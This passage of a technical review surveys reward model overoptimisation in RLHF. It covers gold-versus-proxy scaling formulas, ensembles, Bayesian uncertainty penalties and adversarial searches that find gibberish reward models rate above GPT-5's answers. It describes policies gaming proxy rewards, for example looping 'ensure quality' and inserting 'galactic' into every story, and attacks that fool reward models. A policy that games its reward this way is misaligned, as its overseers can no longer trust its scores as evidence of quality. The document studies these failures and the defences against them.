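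With the language check alone, the model stopped using the wrong language but added material that wasn't in the source. spBLEU ended lower than it started, while xCOMET, another learned score, went up. The word-matching score fixed the problem of added material by penalizing words without a counterpart in the other text. But it also rewarded copying words from the source, so Liu and colleagues had to detect and mask stretches in the wrong language. Raising the weight on word matching from 20 to 25 lowered spBLEU on the validation set from 19.7 to 16.7.

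The final version improved the translations. People preferred its output to the starting model's in 42% of comparisons from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and judged the two equal in 34%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. The team chose between settings using spBLEU because it is a fixed rule, whereas training might have inflated the scores from a learned model. Word overlap was a poor reward in 2017, but it is still useful for checking a policy that was not trained to maximise it.

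Models can still collapse when trained on several rewards at once. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes training translation models on a combination of a learned score, a language model's grades and a measure of correct terminology. The models tended to become repetitive late in training.

Learned scores can also mislead people who compare finished systems. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking for the field's annual competition may favor translation systems that use such a score for best-of-n selection. The official ranking uses human judges.

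## A large reward model standing in for the human judge, 2022–2024

The human ratings of Reddit summaries in 2020 covered only a handful of policies, too few to trace in detail how quality changes during optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labelers by using a large reward model instead, which let them score as much text as they liked and fit formulas to the results. Other researchers used the same design to test remedies, and one team trained a policy until it repeatedly wrote "ensure quality and quality".

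### Gold and proxy

The substitute for people, the gold model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiment treats its scores as the truth:

1. The starting policy writes pairs of responses to instructions, and the gold model labels the one it scores higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
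2. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learn from those comparisons. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. The researchers optimise a policy against one proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and use the gold model to check the results.

The policy never trains on the gold score. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

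Human judges would need to make about 2,500 judgements for each point on such a curve to tell a 52% preference from an even split, and fitting a curve takes many points. Best-of-n sampling would require even more judgements. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring them took about 700 hours of processor time. At a minute per response, one person working full time would need about a century to score them all.

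### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method and each proxy. The strength of the KL penalty is also written β, but it is a different quantity. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

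The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the results to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted them well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

To find the best-of-n peak, take α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values. The score is d − 0.2d², and its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5. In general the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β, which is 1.25 here. The KL divergence at the peak is 2.5², or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 drafts:

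| Drafts (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Beyond the peak the score falls slowly. It would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion drafts.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. Its formula for the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are also invented values, the score peaks at 1.79 at 20 nats and falls back to zero at 148 nats. At 250 nats, where OpenAI's summariser wrote "thoght wise", it would be −1.65.

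In the real experiments, as in OpenAI's 2020 work, PPO moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n for the same gain, and it used more KL before the gold score fell. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO eventually reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A small change in β moves the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gold score there from 1.79 to 2.24.

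Training on more comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same.

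The team also trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty, which they left out of all their other runs. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

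The formula also gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers retrain the proxy k times and the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round. If α and β stay the same, the total gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd log k. For the example with a peak at 20 nats, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a score of 1.79, but the real gain is probably smaller. Gao and colleagues didn't test the assumption that the constants stay the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

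### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then

average gold score = proxy score × (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, responses with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. The average gold score still rises with the proxy score, but only half as fast.

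The measured gold scores fell, so another effect was involved. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. It could similarly score strings of approved fragments above sentences. The team didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that larger proxies, which presumably generalise better, have a smaller β.

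Text can stay readable while its gold score falls. The paper gives best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 drafts was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a grammatical description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a lower gold score. The least coherent answer was the single unselected draft, which said that a clam is "of a moistest nature".

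### A loop about integrity and quality

Reinforcement learning can produce stranger text because it changes the policy. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a project for simulating human feedback. The proxy score kept rising through training, but the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps.

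The paper prints in full one response to a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response begins with a stiff but readable sentence about judging companies by their donations, followed by a claim that companies should ensure transparency, compliance, integrity, trust and credibility. The list starts to repeat, and by the end the response is just "ensure integrity and quality and ensure quality and quality" over and over. The word "ensure" appears nearly 50 times, and the response never names a company.

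The proxy gave this response 7.1 and the gold model gave it −0.9. The two models use different scales, so the 8-point difference means little. It matters more that the average proxy score had risen during training while the average gold score had fallen.

This nonsense differs from GPT-2's "sound flowed instantly easily" in 2019, where hardly any two neighbouring words belonged together. Most short stretches of this text are acceptable English, such as the stock corporate phrase "ensure trust and credibility", and it keeps vaguely to the subject. It breaks down over longer stretches, where it adds nothing new, lists quality alongside quality and never finishes its last sentence. Like the 2019 samples, it repeats approved words. The KL penalty probably does little to stop such a loop, as with the repeated notes in the GPT-2 music experiment.

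Coste and colleagues give a milder example, produced after 3,000 steps of PPO against a single proxy. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the policy names the right one, then describes it repetitively, using the phrase "major hub" seven times. Every sentence is grammatical, but the text mentions a nonexistent commuter rail line called Space Needle. This kind of repetition may turn into the "ensure" loop if training continues, but the papers don't follow one policy through both stages.

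### Five reward models instead of one

If different reward models make different mistakes, a policy should find it harder to exploit several at once. Coste and colleagues tested this with an ensemble of five proxies. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer. The researchers tried three ways of turning five scores into one reward:

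- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalizes disagreement

The toy reward model that gives 2 points for each pleasant word and deducts b points for each grammatical error shows how these rules differ. Comparisons of fluent sentences don't determine b, so five copies might end up with values of 3, 1, 0, −2 and −2. A string of eight pleasant words that counts as six errors then scores −2, 10, 16, 28 and 28. A sentence with two pleasant words and no errors scores 4 from every copy. With λ at 0.5, the rewards are:

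| Text | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| String, copies disagree about b | 16 | −2 | −48.8 |
| String, every copy has b = 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Averaging cancels the random differences in b, but the string still gets the highest score because all five copies reward pleasant words. The two cautious rules reject the string if the copies disagree on its score.

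A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Because human labelers often disagree, the team also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped at random. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimisation, while the cautious rules did not.

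Those percentages describe average scores. The difference was smaller in prompt-by-prompt comparisons. With flipped labels, the ensembles' choices beat a single proxy's about 58% of the time.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without visibly reducing performance. With a single proxy reward model, eliminating overoptimisation took a penalty of 0.2, and the final gold score was clearly lower.

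Developers can't use loss on held-out comparisons to pick the best of the five proxies in advance. The proxy with the worst loss did not overoptimise, while others with better losses did.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using comparisons made by people. The Google team suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network would make the same errors. They therefore pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. For each task, they trained five reward models from each version, giving 25 per size.

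The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 16 summaries of the same post, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different summaries first more than half the time. Their disagreements grew during reinforcement learning, as the policy's outputs became less like the text the reward models had trained on.

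Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. A larger reward model judged the best-of-n results, and these are the shares of its comparisons in which the chosen summary beat the starting model's:

| Reward for choosing summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five from one pretraining run, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs, mean score | 90% |

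Even the best ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five exploits that every reward model in the ensemble rewarded. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

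These exploits are all readable, so the paper doesn't show that ensembles share a taste for gibberish. It does show why averaging can't be a complete remedy. Write each member's score as

score = true value + shared error + the member's own error

If the ensemble members' individual errors are independent and average zero, taking the mean of k members shrinks those errors to about 1/√k of their usual size, which is 45% with five members and 10% with a hundred. Averaging doesn't reduce the error that all members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved that as the ensemble grows, the optimal policy's expected gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the members' common average, which still contains the shared bias.

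Penalizing disagreement between reward models doesn't help with a shared error either, because the models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble's disagreement tends to reflect its uncertainty on borderline cases but understate it far from the training data. A heavily trained policy ends up producing outputs far from that data.

### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

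Yang and colleagues tried to get an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, although many slightly different sets would fit the comparisons about as well. A Bayesian reward model takes that whole range into account. Its score for a response becomes a bell curve, with a mean and a variance, and the variance is large if the plausible sets of weights disagree about the response. The reward is then

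reward = mean score − k × standard deviation

or the same with the variance in place of the standard deviation. In the toy model, the plausible weights would include many values of b. If b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the string with six errors has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 12. The sentence has no errors, so its score of 4 is certain. With k = 1 the two tie at 4, and any larger k favors the sentence.

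The approximate variance estimate covers only a small set of added weights and treats the original network as fixed. It can therefore miss errors inherited from pretraining, as can an ensemble built on one pretrained network.

In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 drafts, the gold score of the drafts picked by the ordinary proxy eventually fell, and the uncertainty penalty reduced this decline considerably. An ensemble also helped, and an ensemble of Bayesian reward models did better still. Yang and colleagues report that the penalty helped in reinforcement learning too, but their detailed results are for best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy and so can't drive it into an "ensure" loop.

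*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests a more recent Bayesian design in the same way, with up to 405 drafts and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The ordinary reward model scored the drafts it chose higher than the other two models scored theirs, but the gold model gave its choices the lowest scores of the three sets.

### Could nonsense fool the gold model?

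The gold model is a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it might also rate nonsense highly. If it deducts too little for bad grammar, the proxies trained on its labels probably will too. A policy could then write increasingly ungrammatical text while both scores rose, and the experiment would record an improvement.

The published samples show signs of smaller errors. For the riddle about holes and water, the gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and the best of 30,000 drafts a score of 0.55. That draft calls a pothole "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", and most people would surely prefer "A sponge".

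Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with their larger reward model, which had learned from the same human comparisons as the models it was used to check. They found more overoptimisation when they used Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge instead. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors, and that their own experiment's design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

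So a falling gold score is much better evidence than a steady one. When it falls, the policy has found something that the proxy overrates and the gold model doesn't. The 2020 decline in human ratings suggests that real judges would often agree, and the fault in the "ensure" loop is obvious without a gold model. But Coste and colleagues' finding of no overoptimisation covers only what their gold model could detect. They also flipped labels at random, which doesn't imitate systematic mislabeling.

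### Later tests of the curves

Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends with open models, and several teams have since examined the formulas more closely. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They prove, for a simplified setting, that the gain in gold score is at most

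σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

Here σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The best of n draws from a bell curve is typically about σ√(2 log n) above average. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of roughly log n, so the gain grows with √K, which is the αd part of the 2022 formulas. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest.

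In their experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. With the smallest proxy, this rule fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), though log M without the square root did nearly as well (0.990). The tests only selected or reweighted responses from the starting model and didn't train a policy, so they provide little evidence about text that the starting model would never write.

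Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, show that reward grows exactly with √K when rewards follow a bell curve, and that √K growth is otherwise only an upper limit. They also estimated the largest possible reward gain at each KL divergence, for summarisation and for safety training. Best-of-n came close to it, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, fell well short. The PPO result agrees with the 2022 finding that PPO uses more KL than best-of-n. Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work by Rafailov and colleagues in which DPO and its relatives also got worse at high KL.

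The gold score doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold score. This proxy still ranks all responses correctly even though every score is wrong, so using it for best-of-n never starts to lower the gold score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows.

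Researchers still use the gold-model design for newer kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies it to generative reward models of five sizes, but its curves don't show steady improvement with size. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward. The gold score, from a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

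When questions have known answers, researchers don't need a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on legal questions and measured its accuracy directly. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer and had more citations and legalese. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was still below 0.01, far too small for any of the 2022 curves to have predicted a decline.

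## Deliberate searches for gibberish that reward models prefer, 2025–2026

The proxy behind the "ensure" loop had only 70 million parameters, and the reward model behind "thoght wise" dates from 2020. Much better reward models are now free to download, and researchers have trained policies specifically to search for gibberish that these models rate above good writing. They found such gibberish for the reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark.

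### A policy that starts outside language

In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two open reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. Both have 8 billion parameters.

Normally, a program turns the policy's tokens into text and then splits the text into tokens again for the reward model, because the two models may number their tokens differently. The researchers skipped this step and passed the policy's token numbers directly to the reward model, a method they call identity token mapping. If number 500 is "dog" in the policy's vocabulary but "Concat", a programming term, in the reward model's, the reward model receives "Concat" each time the policy writes "dog". A November 2026 revision of the paper added a second method, random permutation, which shuffles the vocabulary once and keeps that shuffle for the whole run.

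After the shuffle, even a fluent first answer reaches the reward model as nonsense, so the search starts from text that ordinary training might never reach. Good answers are still possible in principle. The shuffle loses no information, so for any English sentence there is a string of tokens that reaches the reward model as that sentence, but the policy would have to learn to write such strings.

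The rest of the training was conventional. The team used GRPO on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The policy wrote eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens to each prompt, and ten passes through the prompts produced 800,000 scored responses. The paper's GRPO objective includes a KL penalty, but it can't steer this search towards language because the penalty favors fluent text that the remapping then turns into nonsense.

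GRPO suits this kind of search because it rescales each group's scores by their spread:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If eight responses all score between −18.2 and −18.0, the best one is still reinforced as strongly as if the scores were far apart. A policy that produces only terrible text therefore quickly learns which of its responses score highest.

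### Higher scores than GPT-5

The researchers tested the trained policies on 100 new prompts, again with eight responses each. They compared every score with the score of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt:

| Text | Llama reward model: average score | Above GPT-5's answer | Qwen reward model: average score | Above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
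| Identity token mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama reward model scores identity mapping 16 points higher than GPT-5. Under the usual comparison loss, that gap corresponds to a prediction that about one labeler in ten million would choose GPT-5's answer.

In the weakest attack, random permutation against the Qwen reward model, 743 of 800 gibberish responses beat GPT-5's. Of the 57 failures, 48 came from six prompts on which all eight responses lost. On almost all the remaining prompts, all eight won.

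One prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response found by random permutation repeats "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among punctuation and fragments of several languages. The Llama reward model scored it 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

Another prompt asks for the worst thing about being a graduate student. The response found by identity mapping opens with fragments including "surveys", "no pays" and "Thanks", then repeatedly uses the Czech word for "everything" and a placeholder token. It scored 36.50, while GPT-5's response scored 28.75.

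The placeholder results partly from the method. The Qwen policy has a larger vocabulary than the Llama reward model, so the researchers mapped every token ID past the end of Llama's vocabulary to its last entry, an unused slot. Thousands of the policy's tokens therefore became one token that ordinary text would hardly ever contain. Random permutation apparently works without the placeholder, since the strings that recur in the story are ordinary vocabulary entries.

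These fragments are nothing like the pleasant words of the toy model and would be hard to guess in advance. When Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring strings on their small Gemma-based reward model, they found scraps of computer code, which scored as low as −16.97 and did badly whether the question asked for the best thing ever or the worst. Skywork's Llama reward model, however, gives some of its highest scores to text full of such scraps.

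### Random tokens and the last 256

The random tokens in the table scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers on the Llama reward model, so that model gives most nonsense low scores. The untrained policy scored even lower under random permutation, averaging −18.15, and only nine of its 800 responses beat GPT-5. Training then raised the average by 62 points with the same shuffle. High-scoring gibberish is evidently rare, and it took reinforcement learning to find it.

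Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the score builds up gradually. They truncated the identity-mapping responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each version. The shortest versions scored below zero, and the longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. At 1,792 tokens the average was about 7, still well below GPT-5's score, and the last 256 tokens raised it above 30. If every stretch of 256 tokens had contributed equally, each would have added about 4 points, and the first 1,792 tokens would have scored about 29.

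If the reward model simply added up points for approved fragments, the scores would follow that curve only if the last fragments were worth far more than the rest. The researchers conclude that the learned patterns score highly only in a long enough sequence. But the test shortened responses by cutting from the end, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the last few tokens. Removing the same number of tokens from the beginning would help separate the two. Training also rewarded only complete responses, so nothing pushed the policy to write responses that would still score well when shortened.

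### First on seven benchmarks

The Llama reward model had far more training data than any of the reward models that produced the earlier nonsense. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how its developers assembled 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. People checked quality, and language models extended their judgements to the rest. The 26 million comparisons are about 5,000 times as many as OpenAI used for each of its style tasks in 2019. The developers report that their 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best existing 70-billion-parameter model on average.

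*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the main benchmarks for reward models, contains 1,865 prompts, most of which have one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the correct response highest, so guessing would give 25%. Skywork's Llama reward model came first with 84.1, and its Qwen model came sixth with 78.4.

One part of the benchmark tests whether a reward model recognises an answer that stays on topic. The Llama model got 98.4% of those questions right, yet it scored "BrowserAnimationModule" above a story about a dog. The off-topic answers come from language models that received a slightly altered prompt, so they should be fluent answers to nearly the right question. The other sections also mostly compare answers written by language models, so a reward model can rank first on the benchmark without ever having to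 reject gibberish.

Malik and colleagues warn against choosing a reward model for training by its benchmark rank. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score did correlate strongly (0.87) with how well each model picked the best of 16 drafts. But those drafts come from an unmodified language model, so they closely resemble the benchmark's answers.

The benchmark predicted PPO results less well. The team trained policies with 17 reward models and a KL penalty of 0.05. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers, which had started from a different language model than the policy had, hardly helped.

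### Searching where reward models disagree

The remapping gave Zhang's team a head start towards nonsense. A year earlier, researchers at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech had run a search that began with fluent text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored very badly. Their policy started from Llama 3.1 and trained on this reward:

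reward = (score from the target) − λ × (score from the second reward model)

This formula applies only if the target's score is above what an ordinary response to the same prompt would get. Otherwise the policy receives a much lower reward. Both reward models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The tested values of λ ranged from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, an excellent answer that scores 2 from both models earns 2 − 20 = −18, while a response that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model earns 1 + 20 = 21. The heavy weight on the second score matters because, with equal weights, the policy can earn a positive reward from answers that both models rate highly, as long as the target rates them higher. In a test with a gold model as judge, the full method succeeded 93% of the time. Equal weights reduced that to 16%, and removing the requirement for a minimum target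 score reduced it to zero.

Disagreement between reward models was a sign of bad text only in the responses that the search produced, where disagreement was much larger. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 for those responses, compared with −0.05 for ordinary ones. An ensemble that penalizes disagreement throughout training may therefore mostly add noise until the policy has moved far from its starting point.

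The team then attacked three of the top models on the original RewardBench. An attack counted as a success if the target preferred the response to an alternative and the judge preferred the alternative. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing where the responses came from. The comparison method, ordinary overtraining, simply trained a policy on the target's score for three times as long as gave the best results:

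| Target | Success of the search | Success of ordinary overtraining | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Text without punctuation |

Only the Llama-Nemotron responses contain outright gibberish, and even those surround it with other text. Still, the policy started from fluent writing and reached these responses without remapping. The weaknesses were largely specific to each reward model. Attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so a developer could not test one reward model to show that another was free of such weaknesses.

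### Adding the bad responses to the training data

Bukharin and colleagues used these responses to repair reward models. They paired each one with a good ordinary response to the same prompt, labeled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training comparisons. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, repeated the attack on it, and added pairs built from the new responses it found. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. The pairs needed no human labeling because the search was reliable enough for the team to assume that its responses were worse.

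A thousand pairs can have an outsized effect, because the size of each update is proportional to one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the text labeled better. That factor is almost 1 if a new pair labels the toy model's sentence as better than its string of pleasant words. It is 0.12 for a pair of fluent sentences whose label the model already predicts with a probability of 0.88. The texts in the new pair also differ in grammar, so training on it finally provides some evidence about how much errors should lower the score.

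The team used the repaired reward models to train 8-billion-parameter policies, which two language models and another reward model then judged. The policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiments with a gold model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that scores began to fall later.

Two rounds of the method tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the bad responses resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them. Like an ensemble, the search misses any response that both reward models overrate.

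The improvement hardly showed on the original RewardBench, where the conventional reward model scored 83.3 and the repaired one 84.0. A developer comparing those scores would have had little reason to expect the repaired model to withstand training for at least twice as long.

### Whether ordinary training gets there

A search can prove that high-scoring gibberish exists, but a policy in normal training starts out writing ordinary prose and has to get from there to the gibberish. The results with shortened responses suggest that a small amount of gibberish might receive no reward, in which case training would have nothing to reinforce.

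A KL penalty adds to the difficulty. Random permutation scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers on the Llama reward model. With β at 0.05, the penalty cancels that advantage once the log-ratio reaches 526 nats, or 0.26 nats per token over 2,048 tokens. A policy that always wrote the same gibberish would stay under this limit only if the reference model gave each token a probability of at least about 77% on average. Assorted fragments of code and Czech would have a much lower average probability, though a strictly repeating loop might reach 77%.

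The overtraining runs by Bukharin and colleagues fit this reasoning. Policies trained for three times the best number of steps still often wrote good responses, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In the test with a gold model, only about 1% of their responses both scored above average with the proxy and fell in roughly the bottom few percent of ordinary responses by gold score.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) compared a direct search with reinforcement learning on process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of the whole response. For the search, they took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and looked for 100 tokens that would raise the score when appended. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Skywork, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. The strings they found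 were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". On new problems, the same strings raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92.

The search was less effective against larger models. On Skywork's 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score from 0.29 to 0.35 at best. On a Qwen model of the same size, it lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. The Qwen model gives each solution the score of its weakest step, so a solution with steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.2. The researchers think this is why added tokens couldn't inflate the score.

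When the team used reinforcement learning to train policies on process rewards, the outputs were readable, but fewer than 4% of the answers were correct even as rewards exceeded 0.9. Skywork's model rewarded elaborate but faulty reasoning. The Qwen model, which had resisted the strings, rewarded very short solutions that avoided mistakes by saying almost nothing.

The most recent evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), which trained a much larger policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The tasks were replying to patients as a counselor, with a reward model built from psychologists' judgements, and writing short stories, with a reward model built from readers' preferences.

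In both tasks the reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. Nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The stories were still written in sentences, unlike GPT-2's output in 2019.

None of these runs rules out the possibility that ordinary training can produce gibberish. The "ensure" loop and the summaries without spaces came from policies of about a billion parameters that started out fluent. But with current models, readable exploits seem to appear before gibberish does, and benchmark scores are already falling when they appear.

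### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Baldo and colleagues tried to catch such habits as they appeared. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores and looks for bad behavior that the reward model seems to favor. It can then add one penalty to a list. A second language model checks every response against that list, and each match costs half a point:

reward = (reward model's score) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

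The habit of opening with "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty for it was added. By the end of training, the counseling policy trained with penalties scored 3.80 on the outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 for the policy trained on the reward model alone. For stories, the scores were 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without. The reward model, however, gave higher scores to the policies without penalties in both tasks.

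The team also retrained the reward model on the behaviors it had found, much as Bukharin's team had done. The new reward model could still be gamed, and the evolving penalties still gave better results. Retraining fixes the faults already found, but the policy can learn to exploit others.

Another defence changes the reward model without retraining it. *HARVE* (2026) edits the weights w in the weighted sum r = w · h that gives the score. From matched pairs of good and gamed responses, the method finds directions in the embedding h that are associated with gaming and removes them from the weights. For a single direction u of length 1, the new weights are

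w_new = w − (w · u) u

Suppose w is (3, 2) and the second coordinate is associated with gaming. A good response with h = (2, 1) scores 8, and a gamed one with h = (1, 5) scores 13. Removing the second coordinate changes w to (3, 0), so the good response scores 6 and the gamed one scores 3. The paper reports that this method made eight reward models more resistant to gaming with little loss of general accuracy, and that it worked better than fine-tuning. The tests used 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of gaming.

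An earlier remedy needs no examples of gaming. Wu and colleagues trained reward models to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, which also made the models more robust to other kinds of edit. When they used these reward models for alignment, the outputs beat those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. But because paraphrases are fluent, this training doesn't directly show a reward model how much to deduct for gibberish.

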